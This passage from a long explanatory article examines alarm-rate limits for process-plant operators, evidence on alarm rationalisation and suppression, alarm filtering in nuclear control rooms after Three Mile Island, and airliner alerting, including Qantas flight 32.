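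### Students, professionals and a growing backlog

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation vendors in Dayton, Ohio, commissioned experiments from Louisiana State University to find out whether the EEMUA and ISA values were correct. Chemical Processing describes the experiments.

In the first experiment, students of engineering and construction management ran a simulated pipeline in ten-minute sessions with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms each. Some saw the alarms in order of arrival with colours for priority, and others saw them grouped by priority. Response times were the same at every rate up to ten alarms per session. The increase at twenty was statistically significant, though it was smaller when the alarms were grouped. The students kept up with high-priority alarms by neglecting low-priority ones.

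This result fits EEMUA's limit well, since performance held at ten alarms but was lower at twenty. However, the participants were students, and the experiment used equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, unlike a well-run plant. The researchers therefore recruited refinery operators and pipeline controllers for a second experiment. Sessions lasted an hour, the rates were 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes, and the priorities followed the mix that EEMUA and ISA suggest: 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low.

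At 30 alarms in ten minutes, a backlog inevitably formed. An alarm arrived every 20 seconds and took about 26 seconds to handle, so utilisation was 130%. At that rate, an hour would bring 180 alarms and 78 minutes of work, and an operator who never paused would finish about 138 alarms and leave 42 waiting. At 15 alarms in ten minutes, an alarm arrived every 40 seconds and took 19 seconds to handle, which left the operator free for about half the time.

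In the experiment, the professionals spent about as long on high-priority alarms as on medium-priority ones, and less on low-priority ones. At the highest rate, six of every thirty alarms were high or medium priority, and at 26 seconds each they took up about a quarter of the operator's time. An operator who always deals with those first can keep up with them easily while the low-priority alarms pile up. This backlog is tolerable if the priorities are right. Working in priority order would have helped very little at Milford Haven, where 87% of the configured alarms were high priority.

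### Why the two studies give different limits

The ASM calculation gives a limit of about ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals in Louisiana didn't begin to fall behind until between 25 and 30. Much of the difference comes from handling time, and some comes from the studies' different definitions of a limit.

| Handling time | Alarms in ten minutes at 80% utilisation | Alarms in ten minutes at 100% utilisation |
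|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 25 | 32 |
| 26 seconds | 18 | 23 |
| 49 seconds | 10 | 12 |

The 80% column gives a working limit with some reserve. The 100% column gives the rate at which a backlog becomes certain, which is what the Louisiana researchers were looking for. Comparing ten with 30 therefore exaggerates the disagreement. On a like-for-like basis, the professionals' handling times point to a working limit of 18 to 25, about twice the ASM figure.

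The remaining gap is probably due to differences in how much work each alarm required. Operators in the ASM recordings used realistic simulators and had to diagnose and correct upsets across a plant. The Louisiana participants had no duties beyond responding to alarms, and four in five of those alarms were low priority. Both figures may be accurate for the tasks studied.

49 seconds is the safer assumption for a refinery in trouble. Chemical Processing reports the Louisiana results as response times and backlogs, and an operator can respond quickly but choose the wrong action. The experiments do establish that a trained operator's performance does not drop sharply at ten alarms in ten minutes. Strobhar and Harvey, who wrote the article, call the EEMUA and ISA values conservative and say that operators should be able to manage the alarm workload in a plant that meets them.

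Experience also raised the limit. When the professionals repeated part of the students' experiment, the two groups performed about equally at ten alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at twenty. Managers who judge a plant's staffing by performance on quiet days would miss this difference.

The grouped display helped the professionals less than it had helped the students, though 80% of the professionals preferred it. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that grouping matters most when many high-priority alarms arrive. The professionals saw fewer high-priority alarms at a total rate of 30 alarms per ten minutes than the students had seen at 10 per ten minutes.

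### How many plants meet the limits

The ASM Consortium also collected alarm records from its members' plants, mostly in North America. Reising and Montgomery report on 37 consoles. A console is the part of a plant that one operator normally runs. Each plant supplied either one or three months of data.

The average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes and the median was 1.77. About a third of the consoles met the limit of one alarm, and roughly another quarter fell in the manageable range of one to two. Reising and Montgomery concluded that the limit for steady running is achievable.

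No console met the upset limit. The best two had some ten-minute periods with 11 to 20 alarms and none with more. The other 35 all had periods with 31 to 50, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The researchers did not record when upsets happened, so the best two consoles may not have had a serious one.

The averages are biased in both directions. They include every mode of operation, because companies found it too laborious to filter out start-ups and upsets, and this makes them higher than the true steady-state rate. The sample also over-represents better consoles, because companies had alarm records more readily available for them, and this lowers the averages. Reising and Montgomery acknowledge both problems. Their average of 2.3 is about half the figure they give for HSE's survey, but the two studies covered different plants, so the difference is weak evidence of progress.

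The data date from about 2001 to 2003, and no newer benchmark of this breadth seems to exist. In *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* (2014), Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues still called flooding a significant problem despite efforts to improve alarm systems. They also wrote that the usual alarm lists do not fully support operators during an upset. That agrees with the benchmark's main finding, but it doesn't show how many plants could meet the limits today.

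### Deciding which alarms to keep

A plant usually starts lowering its alarm rate by reviewing whether each alarm is justified, a process that engineers call rationalisation. HSE holds that every alarm should be useful and relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry out that response. EEMUA's guide has separate categories, including events and prompts, for messages with no defined response, so a plant can keep the information without presenting it as an alarm.

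Offshore Engineer's *Cause for alarm* describes a typical offshore platform control system as having more than 10,000 individual alarms. At five minutes per alarm, a team would need over 800 hours to review them all.

EEMUA's guide includes a questionnaire that asks operators how useful they find each alarm, using five categories from "action" to "nuisance". Atkinson tested whether operators agree with each other. He had 13 qualified operators work through the same simulated upset with 28 alarms, and analysed the ratings of six in another upset with 23. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect reliability and 0 for none, was 0.18 and 0.20 in the two upsets. Values below about 0.67 are too low even for tentative conclusions.

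All 13 operators in the larger group said that one alarm required action. Their answers for another alarm covered all five categories, although they had all met it in the same simulated scenario. Such ratings are a weak basis for deleting an alarm. A written response is a better test because the review team can check whether it exists and whether operators have time to carry it out.

Atkinson also found that the questionnaire had acquired more authority than its inventors gave it. Bransby and Jenkinson had called the weights in its scoring system "fairly arbitrary". EEMUA's first edition left out that remark and added a target score, warning that the target came from experience, not theory. The third edition, in 2013, still had the target but not the warning. The alarm-rate limits have better support, at least those for the period after an upset, but they also came from a guide whose readers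 may see the number without the reasoning.

Once a plant has decided which alarms to keep, it gives each one a priority. EEMUA describes a method that bases priority on both how serious the consequences would be and how soon they would follow. A leak that could cause a fire in three minutes ranks above one that could spoil a batch by the evening. Priorities determine which alarms wait when the operator falls behind, but they do not reduce the number of alarms.

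### Removing repeats and suppressing by mode

Some alarms sound repeatedly because a measurement hovers around the alarm's set point. If a tank's high-level alarm is set at 80% and surface ripples move the reading between 79.5% and 80.5%, every ripple can raise a new alarm. A deadband stops this by requiring the level to fall further, say to 78%, before the alarm can reset. EEMUA also lists timers that require a signal to persist before it triggers an alarm, and filters that smooth the reading.

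Repeating alarms often top the list of worst actors, the few alarms that account for most activations. Reising and Montgomery collected accounts from plants that had targeted these alarms. One site cut its average alarm rate by nearly 40% with a single review. Most of the problems there came from the original engineering, which had included alarms for unimportant status changes and several alarms for the same condition.

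A second site still had high alarm rates after ten years of rationalising its alarms. It then began to monitor them regularly and fix the most troublesome ones, and the average rate fell by about 75% in six months. This suggests that deciding which alarms should exist is of limited use if nobody follows up on how they work in practice.

Another site did both. Rationalisation lowered its alarm rate by a third, even though the number of configured alarms rose by nearly 20%. Two years of monthly work on the worst actors brought the total reduction to 86%, and by the third year the site was receiving about 6% of the alarms it had started with.

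Companies chose to report these successes, and there were no comparison sites, so they show what is possible, not what a typical plant should expect. The consortium's statistical analysis of its consoles offers weak evidence in the same direction. The researchers chose their model from fourteen candidate measures with only 40 sets of data, and it explained about half of the variation. Average alarm rates were lower on consoles with more rationalised points and on those where staff tracked the worst actors more often. Rates were higher on consoles where staff checked the average rate most often. Reising and Montgomery took this to mean that monitoring alone isn't enough, but plants with bad alarm systems may simply check them more.

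None of this reduces floods much. The second site still had high alarm rates after major upsets, even after its 75% reduction, because most alarms in a flood are good alarms. A compressor trip can set off alarms for low pressure, low flow and low speed, and an operator would want to know about each of these when the compressor should be running. A review of each alarm separately will therefore keep all three, and they will still arrive together.

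Suppression by operating mode addresses this. The control system detects that the compressor has stopped, shows one alarm for the trip and withholds the others until the machine restarts. Reising and Montgomery concluded that plants would need such techniques to meet the upset limit. They also wanted engineers to examine whole floods during rationalisation, not only individual alarms.

A suppression rule can hide a real fault if it is applied in the wrong operating mode. For example, if a compressor is running without oil but the system registers it as stopped, the operator will not get the oil alarm. EEMUA therefore includes an example of a hazard study for suppression, in which a team reviews the plant's operating modes and then the alarms it proposes to withhold in each. IEC has clauses on displays of suppressed alarms, so that operators can see which alarms are being withheld. Experiments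 in nuclear control rooms have also found that removing alarms does not always help operators.

Operators can also silence an alarm temporarily by shelving it. This is useful when a faulty sensor keeps setting off an alarm. The IEC asks plants to keep records of shelved alarms and review them at shift change, because otherwise an operator starting work may not know that a colleague shelved an alarm earlier in the day.

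### How much risk reduction an operator can provide

Alarm rates also matter for the calculations companies use to decide whether a plant is safe enough. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers list independent safeguards and multiply their probabilities of failure. If a vessel would overfill once every ten years and the operator fails to stop it one time in ten, the calculated accident rate is once in a hundred years.

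British regulators cap the risk reduction from an ordinary alarm at a factor of ten. This matches HSE's *Control systems*, which gives one failure in ten demands as typical for operators in a well-designed system. A company that takes exceptional care over alarm management, instructions and training, and regularly checks all of them, may achieve one in a hundred, but no better. The alarm equipment must meet a matching standard.

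Atkinson complains that companies often claim the one-in-ten figure without real justification. The simple queueing model shows how much the claim depends on the alarm rate. It gives the chance that an alarm is still unfinished after a time *t* as *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time to completion. Suppose the operator has five minutes to prevent an overflow and each alarm takes 49 seconds to handle on average. The operator would finish too late less than once in 200 times at one alarm in ten minutes, but about one time in three at ten alarms in ten minutes.

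The second result would rule out the one-in-ten claim even if operators never made a wrong diagnosis. It is pessimistic, because it assumes that operators take alarms in order of arrival, whereas they would take a high-priority alarm first. It is also very sensitive to handling time. With the 26 seconds measured in Louisiana, operators would be late less than once in 500 times at the same alarm rate. A company that claims a factor of ten for a safety alarm during an upset should therefore know how long its own operators take to handle an alarm and how long they have to respond to that one.

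### The rest of the workload

The most common complaint about the limits is that they do not account for everything else an operator does. Members of the ASM Consortium called the EEMUA figures "devoid of context" because they do not specify the unit's size, complexity or degree of automation. Strobhar and Harvey similarly argue that, because operators also adjust controls, talk to people in the field and fill in records, a target for alarms should specify how much other work it assumes.

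The complaint is correct, and the figures already in use allow a rough repair. If the operator should be busy for no more than 80% of the time and each alarm takes 49 seconds, then:

alarms in ten minutes = 600 × (0.8 − share of time on other work) ÷ 49

An operator whose other duties take up half the time can handle between three and four alarms in ten minutes. If other duties take up 72% of the time, the operator can handle only one. On this reading, EEMUA's limit for steady running suits an operator who is busy with other duties, and its limit for upsets suits one who has stopped all other work.

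Strobhar and Harvey defend measuring alarms alone on similar grounds. They argue that setting all other tasks to zero gives the most alarms an operator could ever handle, and that alarms are likely to be the largest part of the work during an upset anyway. The first point is sound, but the second is less certain because upsets also bring telephone calls and urgent adjustments, and the operators at Milford Haven were trying to restart a compressor. A plant that exceeds the limit therefore has good reason to think its operators are overloaded, but meeting the limit doesn't remove the need to check their other tasks.

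HSE (2001) published a method for checking whether a site has too few people controlling a process. It tests whether they can detect, diagnose and recover from an incident in time. One of its principles calls for continuous supervision by skilled operators, and another concerns distractions such as answering telephones. The method does not calculate a minimum number of staff, and a site that fails may be able to fix the problem without hiring anyone.

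American pipeline law takes a similar approach. Atkinson notes that federal regulations require strict management of alarm systems on high-hazard pipelines for natural gas and dangerous liquids. Pipeline companies must also review each controller's total activity and ensure that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to incoming alarms. The rules set no maximum alarm rate, so a low alarm count does not satisfy them if other work, such as telephone calls, leaves controllers too little time to respond.

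## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two control-room operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania faced more than 100 alarms within minutes while the reactor lost cooling water through a valve they believed was shut. After the accident, American regulators ordered reviews of control-room alarms, and engineers built computer systems that suppressed some alarms. Researchers then tested such systems with operators in simulators and found that removing alarms often made little difference to the operators' performance.

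### The alarms of 28 March

Just after four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. A panel light showed that the power to open the valve was off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had shut.

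Craig Faust, one of the control room operators, later told the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" because he had found nothing useful on it. The crew could not suppress the unimportant alarms or pick out the important ones. The printer that logged alarms fell more than two hours behind events and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be a danger, but never resolved the problem.

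The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) cites a second inquiry, the Rogovin report, which blamed the number of flashing alarms and their almost random positions. Some important alarms were outside the operators' direct view and sounded the same as minor ones. A single button stopped all sound and flashing, so operators who silenced the alarms also lost the flashing that drew attention to particular ones.

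Stanton and colleagues cite Three Mile Island as an example of an incident with 50 to 300 alarms a minute, but their source for that range is a private communication about nuclear power stations in general. The Kemeny Commission's count isn't enough to determine the rate. If there were a hundred alarms in five minutes, the rate would be 20 a minute, somewhat below the 26 a minute at Milford Haven.

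About four and a half minutes into the accident, the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut down one of the two emergency pumps that were adding water and cut the flow from the second to a trickle. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the reactor core would have escaped damage if the emergency water had kept flowing. In those four and a half minutes, the two operators could have handled 11 alarms between them at the 49 seconds per alarm measured in refinery training, but the alarms do not explain Frederick's decision. He was acting on a gauge that showed a rising water level in one part of the cooling system, and his training had taught him to keep that system from filling completely.

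At 4.11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building, a clear sign of a leak. This information reached the crew, whereas at Milford Haven nobody could establish whether the crew had seen the flare-drum alarm. Someone in another building telephoned about the water, and Frederick confirmed the reading on the computer. By about 4.39 the crew had switched off the sump pumps because they did not know where the water was coming from. They still did not conclude that the reactor was leaking, which the Kemeny Commission attributed to a severe deficiency in their training. Fewer alarms would have given them more time to think but would not have improved the training they relied on to interpret the readings.

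### From better panels to fewer alarms

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required every plant owner and licence applicant to review its control room in detail, including the alarm panels, and to correct the faults it found. The NRC published a guide for these reviews. Brown, O'Hara and Higgins (2000) later updated the guide's advice on alarms with results from NRC research, and the NRC issued a third revision of the guide in July 2020.

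A review can correct an illegible label or move an alarm next to the controls it concerns. It is harder to reduce the number of alarms on a conventional panel, where a single fault can light dozens of lamps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cites a 1988 study in which operators still found improved panels difficult to use during disturbances. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a guide from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, reported that hundreds of alarms often came in the first several minutes after an automatic shutdown. EPRI recommended that plants use their new digital systems to process alarms before displaying them.

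Such processing applies the kinds of suppression rule used in refineries. The main tests differed in what happened to the less important alarms:

| Test | Treatment of less important alarms | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 1985 | Removed about half of all alarms, with no way to retrieve them | Little effect on performance |
| Fujita, 1988 and 1989 | Gave them a lower priority and a different colour | Operators found second faults sooner in three of four scenarios |
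| Sanquist and Fujita, 1989 | Removed 80% of all alarms and colour-coded the display | More control actions and a longer time to regain control |
| Fink and colleagues, 1992 | Withheld alarms that normally follow a shutdown | Operators missed half as many unusual alarms |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000 | Took about 50% or 75% of alarms off the main displays but kept them available | Few effects on performance |

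### Why the tests disagree

Baker and colleagues tested an alarm filter at Halden, a research centre in Norway with a simulated nuclear control room. In earlier tests there, students who read static screens diagnosed some faults more accurately, though no faster, after a filter had removed alarms. Baker and colleagues gave seven crews of two operators twelve simulated scenarios. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario and 51% of late ones, when many alarms were already active. The filter was meant to prevent this decline but had little effect on it.

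Halving the number of alarms may not be enough. If a disturbance sets off 100 alarms in ten minutes, the filter leaves 50, which would take one person 41 minutes at 49 seconds each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also suspected that a 50% cut might be too small to help. But it warned that the Halden experiment had varied the display along with the filter, so their separate effects cannot be determined from the results.

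Sanquist and Fujita's test showed no such benefit, though by this reasoning an 80% reduction should have worked better. They suggested that the extra control actions might reflect better diagnosis and control. An operator who understands a fault may take more actions to correct it, but this explanation doesn't fit easily with the longer recovery. Stanton and colleagues call the interpretation optimistic.

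The finding may also rest on very few people. In a 1988 paper on alarm filtering, Fujita and Sanquist analysed what three operators said aloud while handling simulated faults, a method called protocol analysis. The operators liked the filter but performed no better with it. The 1989 paper also used protocol analysis, so both papers may describe the same trials.

Fujita's other tests, with nine crews of three experienced operators, had more favourable results. The system showed faults that required action in red, cautions in yellow and normal status in green. The crews identified the first fault no faster than with an ordinary alarm system, but they noticed a second fault sooner in three of four scenarios and took control action sooner in two of four. Fujita concluded that the system made operators less likely to fixate on the first fault. Sanquist and Fujita's display used nearly the same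 colour code, so two versions of one system may have produced opposite results. The larger test deserves more weight, though its benefits depended on the scenario.

After a reactor shuts down, the shutdown itself sets off dozens of alarms, and operators can miss an alarm for an unrelated fault among them. In a study for EPRI, Fink and colleagues tested 15 licensed operators on a display that withheld the expected alarms. The operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did on a typical panel. This is the clearest evidence in favour of suppression, but the display also differed from the panel in other ways. The simulator also reproduced only the alarm system, so the operators did not have to run a plant at the same time.

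The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to separate effects that earlier experiments had mixed together. At Halden, researchers tested six two-person crews of operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland on a full simulator. They combined different displays, amounts of alarm suppression and ways of keeping suppressed alarms available into eight conditions. Each crew worked through one simple and one complex scenario in every condition, for a total of 16 trials.

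All the crews detected and handled the disturbances effectively, and the few differences mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers considered whether a flaw in the test had hidden larger effects. They rejected that explanation because, in their view, every version was well designed, the control room offered plenty of other information, and operators changed where they looked to suit the display. That is plausible, but a test is less able to show that one system is better when every crew succeeds, and six crews is a small sample. Because the researchers deliberately left out poor designs, the result also does not apply to a panel as bad as the one at Three Mile Island.

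The Finnish operators preferred the maximum reduction because it made important alarms easier to find and understand, and they did not identify any important information that the rules had removed. Their judgment is useful evidence that suppression can remove three-quarters of the alarms without removing what a crew needs, at least in the scenarios they faced. Their preference alone does not show that they performed better, since the three operators in the 1988 test preferred a system that did not improve their performance.

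### Speed or clutter

Alarm suppression slows the stream of messages and raises the share that matter. In Stanton and colleagues' message-sorting experiment, detection was affected by the speed of the messages but not by the share that were targets. The 45 participants worked in nine groups of five, one for each combination of speed (a message every 1, 4 or 8 seconds) and target share (2, 6 or 10%). The messages came from a real power station, and the researchers scored detection with an index that combined correct and false detections. Participants also worked on a shape puzzle, which they were told to put second to the messages, and their performance on it was much the same in every group.

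Neither result is secure, because each group had only five people. The published statistics imply that, if speed had no effect, differences between speeds at least this large would occur about 4.5% of the time, just under the usual 5% cut-off. The null result for target share is also weak because some participants saw very few targets. When messages came every eight seconds and 2% were targets, a target appeared about once every seven minutes, so one miss could change a person's score considerably.

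The task was also artificial, as Stanton and colleagues accept. They chose people from outside control rooms to study basic abilities that everyone shares, and anyone could learn the task within minutes. But classifying a message takes one click, whereas responding to an alarm may require diagnosing and repairing a fault. Even the slowest list delivered 75 messages in ten minutes, far above the usual threshold for an alarm flood. The experiment therefore measured how fast people can sort messages, and cannot show how many alarms they can handle. A more realistic simulation by Hollywell and Marshall in 1994 has the same limitation. It found that control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute if they had no other tasks.

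Stanton and colleagues take their result as a reason to put less effort into suppression, but their result for speed suggests the opposite. If a list shows 100 messages in 100 seconds and two are targets, a filter that removes 80% of the non-targets leaves about 22 messages, of which 9% are targets. In the experiment, raising the share of targets from 2% to 10% had no detectable effect. But the filter also slows the list from one message a second to one every 4.6 seconds, and a similar slowing improved detection.

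They answer that operators rarely have to deal with alarms in real time. If an operator can look back through the alarms and has time to think, how fast they arrived hardly matters. In their view, scrolling lists create the problem by forcing people to keep pace. This is a good argument for better displays, but some faults leave no time to look back. At Three Mile Island, Frederick cut the emergency water within five minutes.

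### What a suppressed alarm could have told the operator

Operators act on few alarms, but the others can still inform them. Kortlandt and Kragt, cited by Stanton and colleagues, concluded that operators use the alarm system mainly to monitor the plant. Davey, in *Display Concepts for Maintaining Alarm State Overview During Unit Evolutions*, likewise describes alarms as a way to convey moment-to-moment changes, because a control room has too many measurements for people to check them all regularly.

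Stanton and colleagues argue that operators diagnose faults from the accumulated pattern of alarms, so suppressing alarms makes operators monitor and search more to perform equally well. On this view, even a redundant alarm can be useful. A low-flow alarm after a pump stops adds little if the operator already knows about the pump, but it confirms that the pump has stopped. Without it, the operator has to look for the flow reading. This extra work could explain the longer recovery in Sanquist and Fujita's test, but nobody has shown that it does.

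Three Mile Island shows how a sensible rule for suppressing alarms could hide a fault. When the relief valve opens, the drain pipe beyond it heats up, so an engineer might suppress a high-temperature alarm there as an expected consequence. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, reasoned in much the same way. He knew that the valve had opened and expected the pipe to stay hot for some time. But one emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open valve, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F, which was evidence that the valve had never closed. Suppressing the alarm would have hidden that evidence unless the suppression ended soon after the valve should have shut.

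An operator in the EPRI tests raised a related objection, that suppressing the normal alarms after a shutdown removes their timing, which helps a crew understand what happened. But the order of alarms can mislead. In Stanton and Stammers' example of a leaking tank, the low-level alarm may sound before or after a pump's low-flow alarm, depending on the tank's size, the leak and the alarm settings. An operator who assumes the first alarm identifies the cause will sometimes start with the wrong equipment.

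Adding an alarm is sometimes the most useful change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes systems that raise an alarm when an expected event fails to happen, such as when control rods do not fully enter the reactor after a shutdown. At Three Mile Island, an alarm for the relief valve that had failed to close would have helped more than removing any other alarm. It would have required a sensor that detected the valve's position, because the existing light showed only the state of the power supply.

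### Keeping the information without the interruption

Engineers can stop a low-flow alarm from sounding or requiring a response and still record it on a list that the operator can open. This answers much of the objection that suppressing alarms removes information. At Halden, the Finnish operators preferred this arrangement to a separate, permanently visible list of low-priority alarms, which they thought might distract them or cause someone to read the wrong list. They did not want the alarms deleted, because they used them to confirm events and evaluate disturbances.

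Fujita's crews, who could still see the downgraded alarms, found second faults sooner, while Baker's crews, who could not retrieve the missing alarms, gained little from the filter. This suggests that operators should keep access to filtered alarms, but the evidence is weak because the two tests differed in many other ways.

The Finnish operators were reluctant to scroll through pages of alarms and often gave up on the lists when workload rose, so a suppressed alarm listed there may go unread when the crew is busiest. In a 1984 experiment by Kragt, 24 trainees from chemical plants performed worse when alarms appeared one after another as text than when they appeared side by side, and the gap widened as alarms became more frequent. Canadian nuclear plants that had made screens a primary way of presenting alarms began moving back towards conventional panels, partly because lists became unmanageable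 during upsets.

Operators can recognise an alarm by its fixed position without reading it. The operators EPRI studied extracted information faster and more easily from panels of labelled tiles than from screens. Reiersen and colleagues concluded in 1987 that separate tile panels were unnecessary, but only four of their ten participants were operators. Tile displays can also become overcrowded, as at Halden, where the full display spread about 1,400 alarms over eight screens and users had trouble finding new alarms when many were active. These users recommended keeping the tiles for key alarms.

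The best display also depends on what the operator needs to find out. Stanton and Stammers found that text suits questions about time, plant diagrams suit questions about location, and tile panels suit the recognition of familiar patterns. Similarly, the Finnish operators said that early in a disturbance they wanted to see which alarms were active and where, and that later they wanted the sequence and the measured values. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested combining tiles, lists and alarms on plant diagrams, provided operators can move between them quickly.

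Storing information in a log helps only if the log can record it fast enough and retain it. The printer at Three Mile Island fell behind, and the journals at Milford Haven were overwritten. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also warns that a system with many kinds of rule may become too complex for its users to understand. If operators don't know what is missing, they have no reason to look for it in the log.

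The evidence supports suppressing repeated and irrelevant alarms while keeping them easy to find, but it does not support judging a system by the percentage of alarms it removes. Stanton and colleagues list better measures, including time to diagnosis, operator workload and the quality of the actions taken. A plant can measure these in its own simulator by giving crews the same faults with and without suppression. The tests should include a second fault that begins while the crew is dealing with the first, because Baker's crews missed most and Fujita's gained most in that situation.

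## Warnings on the airliner flight deck

Aviation regulators require aircraft makers to rank alerts by urgency and to hold back those that are inappropriate or unnecessary in the current phase of flight, but they set no equivalent of the refinery limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. This approach works well for a single fault. It was under much more strain on Qantas flight 32 in 2010, when a bursting engine damaged so many systems that the crew needed about 50 minutes for the first round of procedures. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings set off several alerts at once on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Both aircraft crashed, and neither crew had responded as Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment.

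### Why flight decks have no hourly limit

A refinery can judge its alarm system by a long-term average because its operators receive alarms every day. Airliner alerts are rarer and come in clusters. Suppose a crew flies for 999 hours without an alert, then receives 100 in the next hour. The average is one alert every ten hours, which looks excellent but hides the hour in which the crew received all 100.

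EEMUA's limit for the first ten minutes after an upset would fit the flight deck better. But the time pilots can spare for an alert varies far more during a flight than an operator's does during a shift. Just before lift-off, they may have a few seconds to decide whether to stop. In cruise, with the autopilot on, they have time to read a checklist twice. An alert about a minor electrical fault deserves attention in cruise but could be a dangerous distraction during take-off, even if it is the only one that day.

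Pilots also have to keep flying until they can land, even when they fall behind, whereas the crew at Milford Haven could have shut down the cracker. And regulators approve an aircraft before it carries passengers, so they have no service record from which to calculate an alert rate. They can instead examine how the designers have ranked the alerts and when the aircraft will suppress them.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

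The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves airliner designs in the United States. Its rule on flight-deck alerts, section 25.1322, took effect in 1977, and the FAA did not amend it until 2010. The original rule prescribed separate coloured lights for warnings, cautions and advisories. Aircraft makers later developed integrated systems that combine visual, audible and tactile alerts with text messages, and the FAA considers these systems more effective than separate lights. A 1981 FAA study proposed design guidelines to standardise alerts. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), a circular on how to comply with the rule, still cites the study's advice to keep warnings and cautions easy to tell apart.

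Under the current text, in FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), an alert must give pilots the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, if anything. Pilots must be able to notice and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several arrive together. That is the closest the rule comes to a limit on capacity, and it contains no number. It ranks alerts by how soon pilots need to know and act:

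| Level | What the condition requires | Colour | How pilots receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate awareness and immediate response | Red | Through at least two senses |
| Caution | Immediate awareness, with a response to follow | Amber or yellow | Through at least two senses |
| Advisory | Awareness, but not immediately | Any except red or green | Usually through sight alone |

Some dangers, such as rising ground ahead or a sudden change of wind, leave so little time that pilots should not have to hear a general alarm and then look for a message. Under the circular, each of these dangers has its own voice alert or tone and its own visual signal in front of each pilot.

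When alerts coincide, the most urgent comes first. The FAA generally wants each sound to finish before the next begins, unless waiting would make the pilots respond too late to a more urgent alert. An interrupted alert may repeat afterwards if its condition persists. This treats pilots much as Wickens described operators, as people who process one thing at a time.

A condition that pilots don't need to know about should not produce an alert. A sensor failure needs an alert if no other sensor measures the same quantity, but may not need one if several do. Ranking alerts by the response they require also gives engineers a reason to rate some of them low, which the engineers at Milford Haven lacked.

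### Holding alerts back

Aircraft withhold some alerts during certain phases of flight, much as a refinery suppresses alarms in certain operating modes. The FAA calls this inhibiting and gives three reasons for it. The alert may cause a hazard by distracting the pilots or prompting them to respond, it may give them information they don't need, or it may indicate one of several consequences that a single higher-level alert can cover.

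The Airbus A380 divides each flight into 12 phases, from electrical power-up until five minutes after the last engine stops. During take-off and the initial climb, it withholds many of the alerts and procedures it would show in cruise.

Inhibiting an alert during take-off and the first part of the climb usually delays it without deleting it, so the potential harm depends on how long the alert can wait. Suppose this period lasts two minutes. The delay does almost no harm if the fault needs attention within half an hour, but the system has to show the alert without that delay if the fault needs action within 30 seconds. The FAA expects manufacturers to document analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not reduce safety.

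### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010 an A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people aboard. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in its No. 2 engine burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) describes how fragments tore through the left wing, punctured a fuel tank and cut wiring in the wing and the belly.

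The A380 reports faults to its pilots through its electronic centralised aircraft monitoring (ECAM) function. ECAM has three levels of alert, much like those in the American rule, and displays the procedure for each fault in order of priority. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it complete. If a more important fault appears, its procedure replaces the one on the screen.

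The first message was for an overheating turbine. The procedure was to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait a fire warning appeared for a second or two, and the 30 seconds began again. The crew shut the engine down and tried to discharge both its fire extinguishers, but received no confirmation that either had worked. By then many other messages were waiting.

| Minutes after the first message | Event |
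|---|---|
| Under 1 | Nearly all the warnings reset, then reappear 27 seconds later |
| 9 | Crew open the engine page to check whether ECAM itself is working |
| 17 | Aircraft enters a holding pattern |
| 36 | Crew reach the end of the list and begin reviewing the aircraft's status |
| 44 | Crew start the auxiliary power unit to relieve the electrical faults |
| 73 | All required actions are complete |
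| 106 | Aircraft lands |

The crew had told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes. The ATSB says all the initial procedures took about 50 minutes, which probably includes some work done after the first pass through the list.

Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings soon after the engine burst. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that the crew worked through 100 checklists in the air and another 20 on the ground. The counts differ partly because one is of warnings and the other is of checklists, and partly because some checklists came up more than once. For example, when the crew reset the computer that measures fuel, fuel procedures they had already completed came up again.

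If 50 messages arrived almost together and the crew cleared them steadily in 50 minutes, the average message waited about 25 minutes. That rate of about ten messages every ten minutes matches the usual process-industry limit, but the crew started with the whole backlog. With 100 checklists in the same 50 minutes, each would have taken an average of 30 seconds. The actual pace was uneven, and the fuel page alone stayed on the screen for eight minutes while the crew tried to understand the damage.

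### Why ranking could not prevent the flood

Ranking orders the messages but doesn't shorten the list. The systems the crew remembered seeing on ECAM included two hydraulic systems, two electrical circuits, the brakes, the landing gear, the wing slats, the fuel system and the remaining engines. Each fault justified an alert by itself. An engineer reviewing the alerts one at a time would have kept them all, as with the alarms that follow a compressor trip in a refinery.

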